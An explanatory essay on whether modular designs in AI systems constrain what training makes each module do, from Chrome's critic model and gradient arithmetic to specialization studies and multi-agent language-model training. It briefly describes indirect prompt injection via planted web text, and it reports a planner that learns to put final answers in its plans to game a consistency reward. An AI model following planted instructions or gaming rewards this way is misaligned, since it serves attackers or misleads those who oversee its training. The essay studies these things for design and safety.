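# Do architectural separations in AI systems constrain what the systems learn?

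## What architectural separations are and what they are meant to guarantee

An architectural separation divides an AI system into parts, called modules, that differ by design in their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), inputs, outputs or permissions. Whatever passes from one module to another is the interface between them, and it can be a list of numbers or a paragraph of English. Designers usually label each module with the job they intend it to do, such as planning, carrying out a plan, answering a question or checking an answer. But training adjusts the weights to improve a score, which may have little to do with those labels.

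Google's Chrome browser contains a system of this kind. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes an assistant that can act on websites for its user, for instance by finding a T-shirt and putting it in a shopping cart. A planning model reads the user's request and the shop's page and proposes the next action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether that action serves the user's stated goal. If the critic approves, the browser performs the action. Otherwise the critic sends feedback and the planner tries again, or hands control back to the user after repeated failures. The system therefore has a planner, an executor (the browser) and a guard model, which is a separate learned model that checks another model's inputs or outputs.

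Google divided the work this way because of an attack called indirect prompt injection. Someone plants instructions in a web page or a user review, and the planner, which has to read the page to do its job, follows those instructions instead of the user's. The critic therefore receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. Parker concludes that nobody can poison the critic "directly from the web", and a later Google Cloud description repeats the restriction to metadata.

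A reader can learn something about the assistant's behaviour from Parker's flowchart. The critic stands between the planner and the website, and no arrow runs from the web page to the critic. If the browser's code matches the flowchart, page text cannot reach the critic directly. It might still get there through the planner, which reads the page before writing the proposal, and how much gets through depends on what the metadata can hold. The flowchart doesn't show how good the critic's judgement is, because a model that approved every action would fit in the same box with the same arrows.

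The computer scientist David Parnas described a similar gap in ordinary software in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). He treats a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram" and divides a small indexing program in two ways. The first division follows the steps of the processing, like a flowchart. In the second, each module hides one design decision from the others. Changing how the program stores its text would require changes to every module in the first version but only one in the second. Yet the two programs, once assembled, could be identical. The division helps people understand and change the program, but the program can run without it. Parnas's programmers wrote each module to fit its responsibility, whereas in a neural network a training procedure determines what each module does.

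### How training fills in a module

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. The weights in those sums are the network's parameters. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, compare them to knobs that define how the machine turns inputs into outputs. A typical network already had hundreds of millions of parameters in 2015, so nobody sets them by hand.

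Training works by trial and correction. The network receives an example, say a photograph, and produces an output, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output lies from the desired one. For every weight w, the training program computes the gradient ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss L would rise if w rose a little. It then moves the weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

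Here η is the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step over many examples and is usually pictured as walking downhill in a landscape where height represents error.

Backpropagation is the method for computing those gradients when the system has many layers or modules. Suppose module A turns an input into an intermediate value z, and module B turns z into the answer y. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for a weight a inside module A is

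∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂z · ∂z/∂a

The middle factor belongs to B, so module A learns whatever makes B's answer correct. No factor in the product depends on what the designer meant z to represent. Suppose A is meant to count the people in a photograph and B to decide whether the room is over capacity. If B decides equally well when z is the count plus seven, or an estimate of how much carpet is visible, the loss is the same as for the true count. In joint training, several modules learn together in this way, on one objective that scores only the system's final result.

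A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can continue a prompt. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on narrower material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a general-purpose model that learns from a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them with a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so nobody has to supply the desired output. Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

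Reinforcement learning can act on a system of several language models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, built AgentFlow, which answers questions by searching the web and running code. Its formulas specify exactly what each module reads:

| Module | Reads | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | the question, the list of tools, a shared memory | a sub-goal and a choice of tool |
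| Executor | the planner's action, the tools | the tool's result |
| Verifier | the question, the result, the memory | a signal to stop or continue |
| Generator | the question, the memory | the final answer |

In the main experiments, all four modules start from the same language model, and only the planner learns. When an attempt ends, another language model compares the final answer with the correct one and gives every action the planner took the same reward, either 1 or 0. The training program runs several attempts at each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight attempts succeed, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each action in a successful attempt counts as +1 and each action in a failed one as −1. A pointless search in a successful attempt earns the same +1 as the search that found the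 answer, though the effect of pointless searches should average out over many attempts. The reward depends directly on whether the system answered correctly, and only indirectly on whether the planner did the planning.

### Three claims about a boundary

People who call two modules separate may be making any of three claims. The first is that a module has an access limit, meaning that it cannot read, write or trigger something. For example, Chrome's critic cannot read web pages. The second is that a module performs its assigned function, the job its designer intended. The critic's assigned function is to veto actions that don't serve the user's goal. The third is persistence, meaning that an access limit or an assigned function survives further training.

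The access limit and the assigned function can fail independently, as two hypothetical changes to the Chrome assistant show. If the critic approved every action, it would fail at its assigned function, but the access limit would hold because the critic would still read no web pages. If a programmer instead gave a competent critic the full text of each page for context, the access limit would be gone, but the critic might go on judging actions correctly for months, until somebody wrote a page designed to mislead it.

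Even if both claims hold today, they may not both persist. If Google fine-tuned the critic with a reward for every purchase the assistant completes, a critic that vetoes less would score higher. The training would gradually weaken the critic's assigned function, but the access limit would persist because the code that withholds web pages would not change.

The three claims also require different evidence. An engineer can often confirm an access limit by reading the code that passes data between modules. Confirming an assigned function requires testing the module's behaviour, preferably on cases where doing the job and merely raising the system's score lead to different results. Confirming persistence requires repeating the tests after more training, or an argument that the training cannot change the property in question.

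It also matters whether code or learned behaviour enforces a limit. Parker mentions spotlighting, a technique that directs Chrome's planner to prefer the user's instructions over anything written on the page. The planner still reads the page, so the model has to apply this preference each time, and an attacker can try to overcome it.

### Four routes across a boundary

Training can change how modules relate to one another in four ways, even when the diagram stays fixed.

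1. Gradients can pass through the interface. When one module's output is a set of numbers that feeds another module, backpropagation carries the error back and adjusts the first module to suit the second.
2. Modules can share weights. If a planner and a checker are one network under two different prompts, an update that improves the plans also alters the parameters that do the checking.
3. A common reward can select combinations of behaviour. Even if the modules exchange only text and no gradient crosses between them, training favours any pairing of habits that scores well, including one in which the executor quietly does the planning.
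4. An extra input can let a module bypass its neighbour. An executor that receives the original task along with the plan can learn to solve the task directly and ignore the plan.

A designer can close some of these routes and leave others open. AgentFlow's modules pass text to one another, and its method updates only the planner, so no gradient flows from the generator back through the verifier. The modules that start with the planner's weights stay fixed while the planner trains. But the whole system shares one reward, so the planner can still adapt to the frozen modules (those whose weights training leaves unchanged), for example by wording sub-goals in whatever way makes this particular executor succeed. The designers may want this, but it means the planner's skill could depend on modules it will not always be paired with. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes the same combination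 of a trainable planner and a frozen executor in other systems.

The fourth route depends on what information each module receives. In *StructAgent* (2026), a design for agents that carry out long computer tasks, the acting module receives the current state of the task along with the planner's sub-goal. The state is useful to the actor, but the actor might also use it to work out a different sub-goal of its own. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) instead withholds the overall task from its executors. The stated purpose is to limit their scope and keep their reasoning simple. The restriction also narrows the bypass, but can't close it completely, since a planner that writes free text could copy the whole task into its instructions.

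The stop-gradient, a standard tool for the first route, lets a value pass forward but blocks the training signal from passing back. It has no effect on a reward that several modules share.

### Why designers divide systems

Security is the oldest motive for the separations used in AI agents, and it relies mostly on limiting access. Long before language models existed, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* studied the hardware and software structures that protect stored information from unauthorized use or modification. Chrome's designers follow the same tradition by denying the model direct access to stored passwords. This kind of protection does not require the model to have good judgement.

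Legibility requires more. Parnas expected a programmer to be able to study a modular system one module at a time, and Eric Drexler, in an essay on what he calls open agencies, expects something comparable from AI. Some models would propose plans, others would criticise them and others would carry them out, so people and other models could examine the plans. This benefit depends on the models performing their assigned functions, because a written plan indicates what the system will do only if the executor follows it.

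Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, also list recombining and reusing modules among the advantages of modular design, and *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) envisions communities that share and update modules. A module that has adapted closely to the other modules in one system may be poorly suited to reuse, even if that system performs well. Separation can also reduce costs, since an executor can be simpler and cheaper than the planner that directs it (*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, 2025).

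Architectural separation is also meant to provide fault isolation, so that one module's error stops at its boundary or another module catches it. Separating the modules is not enough, because two models can make the same mistake. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* therefore recommends that an automated verifier use a different prompt, persona or model from the planner. A different prompt is presumably the weakest of these options, since the weights stay the same. In Chrome, Google built both the planner and the critic with Gemini, its family of language models. The critic's restricted input shields it from hostile pages, but any weakness that comes from Gemini itself could affect both the planner and the critic.

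### Two expectations

Many designers expect structure to limit what a system can learn. A module cannot use information that never reaches it or take an action it has no channel for. Drexler's *Role Architectures* builds on this. Making a language model behave well in all possible circumstances looks very hard, but a model that performs short tasks in a specific role, with designated inputs and actions, only has to behave well in that role. The architecture describes roles and relationships, and a model of any ability could in principle fill any role. So the architecture limits what a module sees and does without making it less capable.

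Other researchers expect optimization pressure, the tendency of training to find whatever raises the score, to change what components do wherever the structure allows it. The research organisation Ought (2022) describes a designer who starts with a meaningful division of the task, then trains the whole system to improve one global measure of success. Ought writes that such training almost always helps by that measure, but that it "messes with the meaning of the components". Its example is MuZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi with three networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. Because the three are trained together to maximize reward and agree with one another, the apparent world model need not represent the game in any form a person could interpret. This is an argument about what training permits, and it doesn't establish what MuZero's networks learned.

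This second expectation draws on a broader history of AI research. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision built their own understanding into their programs, and that general methods that exploit growing computing power repeatedly overtook those programs. This history concerns performance, so it explains why developers come under pressure to loosen divisions that lower their systems' scores, but it does not show that a module will stop performing its assigned role. Even in Sutton's account, modern vision networks keep convolution, a built-in rule that the same pattern detector applies everywhere in an image.

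The two camps can agree that an airtight access limit holds. They disagree about how much behaviour such a limit rules out, and about whether a component's assigned function can last in a system that someone keeps improving. Ought wants assigned functions to last, and proposes that developers train each component on how well it does its local job. It concedes that systems built this way may be less stable than systems trained on outcomes, because their stability depends on a fairly sharp distinction between components that have a clear role and those that don't.

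## How joint training divides work among modules

A system with only two weights is enough to show how joint training can ignore a designer's division of labour. Suppose the system should multiply its input by six, so the target is y = 6x. Module g(x) = ax has the job of doubling, and module f(z) = bz has the job of tripling whatever g passes to it. The intended weights are a = 2 and b = 3. Joint training scores only the final answer, abx. If the inputs have a mean square of one, the loss is

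L = (ab − 6)²/2

Every pair of weights with ab = 6 has zero loss, including 3 and 2, 1 and 6, and −60 and −0.1. To find out which pair training reaches, take gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

da/dt = −(ab − 6)b

db/dt = −(ab − 6)a

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b makes the right-hand sides identical. So a² and b² always change at the same rate, and a² − b² keeps its starting value throughout training. The starting weights therefore decide the outcome:

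| Starting a and b | a² − b² | Final a and b | What g does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | √6 and √6, about 2.45 each | multiplies by 2.45 |
| 0.5 and 2.29 | −5 | 2 and 3 | doubles |
| 2.29 and 0.5 | 5 | 3 and 2 | triples |

All three systems compute 6x exactly, so testing the final answer cannot distinguish them. The difference appears when someone reuses a module. For example, attaching g from the first row to a correct tripler gives about 7.35x instead of 6x.

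The designer can restore the intended split in two simple ways. One is to fix a = 2, which turns the loss into (2b − 6)²/2 and leaves b = 3 as the only solution. The other is to supervise g's output by adding a second term, (a − 2)²/2, to the loss. The total is then zero only at a = 2 and b = 3, and training from a = 0.5 and b = 0.5 reaches that solution. In both cases the designer has to specify that g should double its input, because examples of 6x don't contain that information.

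Fixing a weight also preserves the split only while the weight stays fixed. Suppose a developer later lets both weights change and retrains the system, starting from 2 and 3, to compute 8x. The difference a² − b² stays at −5, and the weights end near 2.43 and 3.30. Module g no longer doubles its input, although changing only f would have been enough to compute 8x.

The same conserved quantity appears in larger linear networks. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) study two hidden neurons that learn one task at the same time. For each neuron, the squared outgoing weight minus the sum of the squared incoming weights stays constant. A neuron with a larger imbalance learns faster, and it can finish learning the task before the other has made much progress. In non-linear networks, they could also produce or prevent specialization by changing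 the starting weights, whereas earlier work had attributed specialization to the type of neuron. Specialization here means that one neuron handles a feature while others stay idle, which is a weaker condition than a module doing the job its designer chose.

### Modules side by side

The modules g and f work in series. Many systems instead place modules side by side and let training determine which of them handles each input. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this arrangement on artificial tasks whose parts they knew exactly. In the simplest task, each example contains two random inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a marker c that names one of R rules. The correct output is α_c x₁ + β_c x₂, with different coefficients for each rule. The modular systems had R modules, so each module could take one rule. The study compared four designs:

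- A monolithic system is one network that receives everything.
- In a modular system, every module produces an answer and a confidence score, and the output is the average weighted by confidence.
- A "modular-op" system computes those weights from the marker c alone, so the other inputs can't distract it.
- In a "GT-modular" system (for ground truth), the experimenters wire each rule to its own module.

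The experiments covered about 20,000 models, with 2 to 32 rules, five model sizes and three types of network. Every training step used fresh data, so a shortage of examples can't explain the results.

The study measures two different failures. Collapse means that some modules go largely unused while others cover several rules. If p(m) is the average share of the work that goes to module m, the worst-case collapse score is

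C = 1 − R · min p(m)

With four modules, if the least-used module does 5% of the work, the collapse score is C = 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8. Perfectly even use gives 0. A system that picked modules at random would also show no collapse, even though each module would handle some of every rule, so Mittal and colleagues measure specialization separately. One measure is the distance between the table of how often each module works on each rule and the nearest one-to-one assignment. Another is based on mutual information, which is how much knowing the rule reduces uncertainty about which module is active.

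The hand-wired systems performed best in most comparisons and learned faster. Ordinary modular systems outperformed monolithic ones, usually by a small margin, but with only a few rules the monolithic networks did about as well or sometimes better. Collapse and poor specialization both got worse as the number of rules grew, even though specialization would have helped most when there were many rules. Basing module selection only on the marker c reduced these problems a little.

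The modular architecture could represent the hand-wired solution, so the shortfall came from the training. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each model, and doing so might close some of the gap. They suggest extra measures such as penalizing uneven use of the modules.

### Thin connections and scarce neurons

If shared information lets modules' roles overlap, one remedy is to cut connections between the modules. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, measured how many connections must be cut. They built two modules of 100 neurons each and showed each one a different handwritten digit. The system had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit for whether it was odd or even.

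Every neuron connects to the others in its own module. Between the modules, the experimenters allowed only a fraction p of the possible connections. A standard measure of structural modularity, Q, is then

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

The modularity measure Q runs from 0, when the modules are fully connected, to 0.5, when nothing connects them. Two of the three specialization measures didn't begin to rise until Q passed 0.49, which corresponds to about 1% of the possible connections. At Q = 0.35, with about 18% of the connections in place, a wiring diagram would look clearly modular, but the modules showed little or no specialization.

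Later experiments with modules of 25 neurons gave the same pattern. Béna and Goodman (2025) then varied the task and the resources in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. When the two digits were often the same, the modules specialized less, because recognizing one digit revealed much about the other. When the two modules read letters from separate sets, they specialized more. So the task must have separable parts for the modules to specialize.

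Limited resources also encouraged specialization, but which resource mattered most depended on the inputs. The number of connections between modules was the main influence when each module received only its own digit, while module size mattered more when both received both digits. In the second case, specialization appeared around the size at which a single module became too small to recognise both digits. A narrow layer of five neurons after each module also helped, probably because it kept the final layer from doing the modules' work.

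In some versions, each module produced its own answer and the system used the more confident one. With this arrangement, one module often became the main decision-maker and learned to predict both digits, while the other supplied context. This is a division of labour in a sense, but not the one the task was built around, and the measures score it as low specialization.

Specialization also changed while the network was processing a single input. With many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. With noisy images, it kept falling because each further exchange carried new information. A measurement at the final step could therefore miss a module that had specialized earlier. The networks were tiny and did only one kind of task, so the exact threshold for Q probably won't carry over to large models. But the task was about as favourable to specialization as possible,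 and moderate separation still failed to produce it.

### What each module can see

*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter condition, based on a mathematical analysis of linear networks trained on a family of tasks loosely modelled on following navigation commands. One task has eight objects that differ in size, shape and colour. Each object also has its own position, which identifies it. The network has to produce turns that depend on the features, plus one memorised behaviour for each object.

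A network can work out the turns from the features or look them up from the identity tags. Both methods fit the training data, but only the first works for an object the network hasn't seen. A module that learned the feature rule by itself would need three suitable examples, while learning the whole task requires all eight. Three random examples are enough for the feature rule with probability 57%, and four with probability 91%.

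The paper derives exact equations for how such networks learn from small random weights and uses them to compare three architectures. A single dense network mixes the two methods on every task in the family. Giving each type of output its own hidden layer removes some of the mixing, but the module for turns still uses the identity tags if it receives them. That module learns the feature rule cleanly only when the split is complete and it receives only features. Neural module networks, which assign modules to the steps of a question, are meant to achieve this kind of split.

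Jarvis, Klein and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a module meant to recognise the colour red. If many of the red things in its training images are Ferraris, the module can learn to detect the logo instead of the colour. It might then look for features of a car when asked to find a red ball.

They also tested the idea outside linear networks, on images of three handwritten digits in a row. The network had to label each digit separately and also label the whole number, from 0 to 999, as one of a thousand unrelated categories. One version was a single dense network, and the other had two streams, each with half as many filters and each producing one kind of label. Only the split network's digit-by-digit labels generalized well to new images. Both streams received the whole image, so dividing only the labels was enough here. This is consistent with the theory, because the images contained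 no separate identity tag that a module could use.

### Using the same module twice

In *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization and Training Efficiency?*, Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025) compared dense and modular networks on tasks with known structure, building different amounts of that knowledge into the architectures. Networks that used the same module in several places learned more efficiently and generalized better, even when training data were scarce. The researchers attribute this advantage to specialization within the modules and less redundancy.

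The two-weight example suggests why reuse could have this effect. Suppose the system must still compute 6x as f(g(x)), but must also compute 4x by applying g twice. The weights must now satisfy both ab = 6 and a² = 4. The only solutions are a = 2, b = 3 and a = −2, b = −3, and training from a = b = 0.5 reaches the positive pair. The second use of g constrains the weights as direct supervision did before, but without labels for g's output.

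This is consistent with the poor results for ordinary modular training, since here the designer has built the reuse into the architecture. Networks seem bad at discovering reuse by themselves. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The networks could have used the same weights for both pairs, but they learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights.

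Researchers used learned weight masks to find which weights a trained network used for each part of a task. They froze the network's weights and gave each one an adjustable probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. They then trained those probabilities on one part of the task, such as the first sum, with a penalty for keeping weights. The remaining weights formed a smaller network that could do the first sum. The researchers also inverted the mask, deleting those weights and keeping the rest. In a recurrent network, this cut accuracy on the first sum from 100% to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%. In a feedforward network, accuracy with the inverted mask was 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second.

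In a related test, one network either added or multiplied, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for the two operations overlapped most near the inputs and outputs and less in the middle layers. So ordinary networks specialize to some extent without designed modules, but where they share weights depends more on where the inputs and outputs attach than on how similar the calculations are.

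### Reading information out and taking it away

A search over weight masks can find a working subnetwork even inside a network with random weights, so a mask alone might show what someone could build from a network's weights rather than what the network does with them. Béna and Goodman checked for this problem in their own version of the method and found that masks worked substantially better on trained networks.

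Decoding has a similar problem. To decode information, a researcher trains a separate classifier, called a probe, to read it from a module's activity. When Béna and Goodman retrained a module's whole readout to name a digit, the readout did very well even if the module's recurrent weights were random. The activity still contained most of the original image, so the readout could recognize the digit itself. They added the five-neuron layer partly to prevent this. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, and other parts of the system may never use it.

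Ablation tests whether part of a network matters by switching it off or deleting it to see what is lost. An ability counts as detachable only if removing a part eliminates that ability while leaving others mostly intact. Information can be easy to decode from a network even when no detachable part holds it.

*Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) shows this in three language models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers first looked at four subject areas: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. A simple probe could identify a question's subject area from the models' internal activity with more than 85% accuracy. The researchers then searched for neurons that were mainly active for one area, which they defined as at least 60% of the neuron's average activity summed across the four areas.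 A neuron with no preference would have 25% in each. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models reached the 60% threshold.

Next they switched off the 2% of neurons with the strongest preference for each subject and compared the damage with that from switching off the same number of random neurons. Performance fell on the target subject, but also on the others. The average damage to the target subject was at most 2.4 times the average damage to the others. This is consistent with weak specialization, but not with a biomedical part that someone could remove without harming performance on other subjects.

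The results were very different for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed the 60% threshold, and the groups of neurons for different languages hardly overlapped. Switching off the top 2% of neurons for a language raised the model's prediction error on that language by an average of 1.82 to 3.37 nats, depending on the model. This means the probability the model gave to each correct piece of text fell by a factor of roughly 6 to 29. The average effect on the other languages was close to zero.

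Even these detachable groups didn't match their labels exactly. Switching off the neurons for code lowered the models' scores on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off random neurons did, even though the problems are in English. Deleting "the code module" to make a model worse at programming would also make it worse at school mathematics.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training text. Chinese and English use largely different tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), so training on each adjusts different weights, whereas biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the training data, since they studied only finished models. They also searched by measuring how active each neuron was, and another method might find subject groups that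 theirs missed.

### When structure does produce specialization

Competition between modules can make them specialize without anyone specifying what each one should do. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided one layer of an image classifier into four modules and trained the network in three ways. The first was ordinary training, and the second added a penalty that concentrates the weights inside the modules, which makes the network's structure modular. In the third, competitive version, only the module that responds most strongly to an image stays active, and two extra loss terms encourage a clear choice for each image and equal use of the modules overall. They measured specialization by the mutual information between an image's class and the chosen module, which is at most about 1.39 with four modules.

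| Training | Accuracy on 100 image classes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| Clustered weights | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.649 |

Clustering the weights barely changed what the modules did, while competition made them far more specialized at about the same accuracy. The ablation results are less clear. Removing a module lowered accuracy on its own classes more than on other classes, by 11.0 percentage points under competition and 10.6 in the ordinary network. The networks differed more in how far accuracy fell on the other classes, which was an average of 11.4 points under competition and 21.6 in the ordinary network.

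Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same extra terms in the loss but with all four modules active. The modules still came to favour different classes, but they worked poorly when used one at a time because each had learned to rely on the others. A designer who wants modules that can work alone therefore has to train them to work alone. Mixture-of-experts training applies the same principle on a much larger scale by sending each input to a few modules.

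Training that exploits the task's structure can also make a modular design more useful. On a test with new combinations of images, *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) reports 42.6% accuracy for a monolithic network, 45.3% for an ordinary modular one, and 49.9% for a modular one trained with a method tailored to the task's modular structure.

The methods that produce specialization differ in how much the designer has to know. Supervising a module's output requires knowing the right intermediate answers. Dividing the inputs requires knowing which features belong to which job, and one stray feature can spoil the division. Building in reuse requires knowing where the same operation recurs. Using thin connections and small modules requires less knowledge, but it works only if the task has separable parts. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, the thinnest connections also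 lowered accuracy.

Competition between modules requires the least knowledge from the designer, but it also gives them the least control over the result. In Rossigneux and Haroun's networks, some modules came to handle dogs and others vehicles because those groups suited the classification task. A designer who wanted one module for shape and another for colour would still have to build that distinction into the training through labels, restricted inputs or gradient routing, which lets chosen data update only chosen weights.

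## Modules with assigned jobs in question-answering and language-model systems

Neural module networks, which date from 2016, were an early attempt to build a question-answering system from trained parts with names a person could understand. A parser turns a sentence into a short program, and the system runs the program with one trained module per operation. The sentence "All the dogs are black" becomes

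`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

An object detector first draws boxes around everything in the image that might be an object. The module `find[dogs]` gives each box a probability of containing a dog, and `filter[black]` takes those probabilities and should keep only the black dogs. The `count` module turns each set of probabilities into a number, and `equal` compares the two numbers. If the image shows two dogs and only one is black, `equal` compares 2 with 1, so the sentence is false.

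The program explains the answer only if each module does what its name says. Training usually scores only the final answer, so it doesn't determine how the modules divide the work, just as requiring the two weights to multiply to six didn't determine either weight. Earlier researchers had mostly checked the modules by looking at a few examples. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) checked them systematically on two datasets. NLVR2 asks whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images, and DROP asks questions about a passage of text that often require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Annotators marked the correct output of each module for 536 NLVR2 examples and 215 DROP questions. The test used correct programs instead of the parser's, so parsing mistakes could not affect the result.

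The score for the image modules was F1, which combines the share of selected boxes that are correct with the share of correct boxes that were selected. Perfect modules would score about 0.89, because the detector misses some objects. The basic network answered 71.2% of the NLVR2 questions correctly, almost as many as a comparable model without modules (71.7%), but its modules scored only 0.11.

One reason is that some modules took over the work of others. In an image with two dogs, `find[dogs]` missed one of them, though the system still gave the right answer. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the miss to `find` having taken over the work of `filter`. The underlying language model makes this easy because it encodes each word together with its context. The vector for "car" in "red car" can encode that the car is red, so `find[car]` can learn to find only red cars, leaving nothing for `filter[red]`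 to remove.

### Three ways to count

The design of `count` also affected what the modules before it learned. Subramanian and colleagues compared three versions:

- Layer-count receives the probabilities and the visual features of the boxes, and passes them through a small network. It can learn to recognise dogs by itself, so `find` has less reason to.
- Sum-count adds up the probabilities and has no weights. If the total is too low, training can correct it only by changing the probabilities. But two overlapping boxes can count one dog twice, and twenty boxes at 5% each add up to a dog that isn't there.
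- Graph-count has fewer than 300 parameters. It learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore unlikely ones, but it never sees the visual features.

With Graph-count, they also tried training `find` and `filter` beforehand on a different dataset that gives the locations of objects. In addition, they tried blanking out all the words except the ones a module needs, so that the representation of "car" no longer includes information about "red".

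| Version | Accuracy | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, words blanked out | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, modules trained beforehand | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph-count with both measures | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The best version was 2.5 percentage points less accurate but more than quadrupled the module score to 0.47, which is still about half the maximum. Scores were much lower for rare objects than for common ones. The `find` module averaged 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins.

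On DROP, the researchers measured how far each module's output was from the annotators' choice, so lower module scores are better. Supervising some of the module outputs improved the module score from 11.2 to 6.5, and the system's performance rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. A version without the sorting and comparison modules had a module score of 8.4. Without a module to pick the longest touchdown, for example, `find[touchdown]` has to pick it. Another version had a module that could bypass the others and read an answer straight from the passage. In the systems trained without correct programs, this shortcut raised performance from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened the module score from 6.9 to 9.5.

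The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules generalize better to new kinds of questions. When the DROP system was trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums, supervising the modules raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. Three similar tests on NLVR2 showed no such benefit, and the least faithful network tended to generalize best.

### ReMA's planner and solver

In a system of language models, a module usually gets its job from a written prompt. The model can often do that job reasonably well before any further training, so the main question is whether the modules keep their roles during that training.

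*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides mathematical problem-solving between two language models. A "meta-thinking agent" writes a plan, and a "reasoning agent" receives the question and the plan and works out the answer. In the simplest version, the agents start as separate copies of one model, and training alternates between them, updating one while the other is frozen. The reasoning agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a negative reward for a wrong one. The meta-thinking agent's reward is the average correctness of the answers that follow from its plan, minus a point if it puts its own answer in the box reserved for final answers.

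The division can help, at least on seven mathematics benchmarks. Averaged over these, this system scored 53.1% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 50.5% for a single model trained by reinforcement learning and 50.2% for the untrained model. It also had the best average with two Llama models.

The division of roles between the planner and the reasoning agent broke down when the reward changed. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues kept the prompts the same but rewarded the planner for consistency, measured as the share of the reasoning agent's sampled answers that agreed with each other, whether or not they were correct. Giving the reasoning agent the answer is an easy way to make its ten attempts agree, and the planner began to include the final answer in its plans, even though the penalty for boxed answers still applied. The reasoning agent then started checking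 the planner's solution. One stock phrase about going through the solution to ensure its correctness became 30 times more common than under the ordinary reward. Wan and colleagues call this a role reversal.

The planner could break a problem down, rewrite it or add nothing. A 1-billion-parameter model quickly settled on adding nothing, while an 8-billion-parameter model learned to plan more for harder problems.

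### Lazy agents

ReMA also has a version in which the agents take several turns. Both roles use the same weights under different prompts, and training updates them together. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that one agent in this version tends to stop contributing, which they call lazy behaviour.

In one of their examples, the system has to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner accounts for the two Ls but not the two Es, and calculates 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent returns a blank. The planner then marks the problem as finished, and the reasoning agent repeats 2,520. The correct answer is 7!/(2! · 2!) = 1,260. If the reasoning agent had done the counting itself, it might have accounted for the second E.

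To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text) to everything an agent had written in one turn. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the predictions for the next turn changed. The divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, which here means the blocked turn had no influence.

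Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell nearly to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 went from 75.0% to 74.4%, so here the system lost its division of labour without becoming more accurate. Prompts that forbade trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6% and narrowed but didn't close the gap in influence.

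Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns. If one attempt succeeds in two turns and another in four, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Training therefore reinforces each move in the shorter attempt twice as strongly. Lazy attempts did take fewer turns on average during the first 20 training steps.

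This accounts only for successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues write that a short failed attempt is also penalized less than a long one, but their formula implies the opposite, because the larger weight on a short attempt also strengthens the penalty when it fails. The bias would therefore encourage laziness mainly on problems the system can already solve.

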